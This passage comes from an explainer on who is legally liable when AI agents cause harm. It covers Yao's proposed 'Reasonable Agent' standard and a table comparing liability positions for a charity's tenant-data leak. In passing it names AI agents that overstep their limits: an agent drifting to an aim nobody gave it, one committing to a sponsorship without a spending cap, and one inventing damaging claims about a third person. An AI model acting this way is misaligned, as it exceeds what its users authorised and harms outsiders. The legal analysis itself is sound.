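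Insurance can spread the cost of either rule, and insurers have begun to sell AI liability policies to small businesses. Yao notes that insurance determines who pays, but not who is responsible and why. It can also make people careless, unless premiums depend on how well they guard against harm.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a middle course in which courts would use the log to find the step where the job departed from what the user authorised. Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction, and one job can include more than one.

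In **pure tool use**, the person controls each step, and ordinary rules about defective products apply. In **collaborative planning**, the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent recommends an action and the person carries it out. In **autonomous drift**, the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it.

Yao compares the user of an agent that chooses its own means to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client says what to build but not how, and generally doesn't answer for the contractor's careless methods. In the Davos case, the developer or deployer might therefore be liable for letting the agent agree to a sponsorship without a spending cap or confirmation. Drift is more like an employee abandoning a delivery to run a private errand, for which the employer doesn't answer. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

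The comparison with a contractor is imperfect, because an injured person can sue a contractor but not an agent. Yao addresses this by holding the companies behind the agent responsible, so the result depends on a policy choice as well as the analogy.

Under the proposed standard, a developer takes reasonable care if its product does four things:

- It describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
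- It shows the sources and uncertainty behind its recommendations.
- It checks during a long job that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- It keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A court could count a missing or selective log against whoever controlled the logging. This matters because the company with the most to lose often holds the evidence.

A user who knowingly switches on autonomous operation takes on more responsibility. Yao treats the choice as part of the record. If the user understood it, and it was specific and in proportion to the risk, a court could assign the user a larger share of the fault or find that the user had accepted the risk. But switching on autonomous operation doesn't authorise everything the agent does. Permission to "send replies autonomously", for example, doesn't cover inventing damaging claims about a third person. A product that treats it as if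 it did is still defective unless it gave detailed warnings, limited the permission or asked the user again first.

This is fairer than a rule that treats every user of autonomous mode alike. It also means that a setting that was on by default and that the user never noticed shouldn't count as a choice. Yao acknowledges that no one has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may get used to confirmations. The second problem is serious because people approve many dangerous actions when they face a long series of prompts. A vendor could meet the standard on paper by adding more prompts, then blame the user for clicking through them.

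### Testing the positions on the charity's leak

The table shows who would have to pay the tenants under each position. It applies the proposals as their supporters describe them, not current law.

| Position | Ignored warning | Invisible fault | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers for everything | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Burgess | Analyst | Vendor, for a serious bug | Vendor, if the new default was negligent |
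| Negligence | Charity, for its analyst's carelessness | Nobody, unless the vendor was careless | Vendor, and perhaps the charity if it should have read the notice |
| Strict liability for deployers | Charity | Charity | Charity |
| Strict liability for vendors | Vendor, perhaps with a reduction for the analyst's carelessness | Vendor | Vendor |
| Yao | Mainly the charity, if the warning was clear and specific | Vendor, for a defective product; the missing log entry also counts against it | Vendor, because nobody confirmed a high-risk action |

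If the user answers for everything, an analyst who did everything possible is as liable as one who ignored a warning. That is hard to defend as a judgement of blame, and an analyst is unlikely to have $50,000 anyway. A negligence rule works well when the analyst ignored a warning, but it may leave the tenants with nothing when no check could have caught the fault.

It is best for the tenants if they can claim from the charity in all three cases, because the charity held their details and chose to use an agent, and tenants can't be expected to investigate a vendor's software. The charity should then be able to recover from the vendor what it paid for the invisible fault, and most or all of what it paid for the missing check. Liability caps in vendors' contracts now largely prevent this, so a small charity could end up paying for a fault that only the vendor could have fixed.

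Blame should depend on what each person knew and could have done. The analyst who ignored a clear warning deserves blame, though less if the message looked like 200 harmless ones before it. Most of the blame for the missing check belongs to the people at the vendor who removed a safeguard without telling users plainly. A manager at the charity who read the notice and did nothing would deserve some too.

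Nobody at the charity deserves blame for the invisible fault. The vendor's engineers do if ordinary testing would have found it, and otherwise perhaps nobody does. The tenants should still get their $50,000, and both organisations owe them an explanation of what happened.
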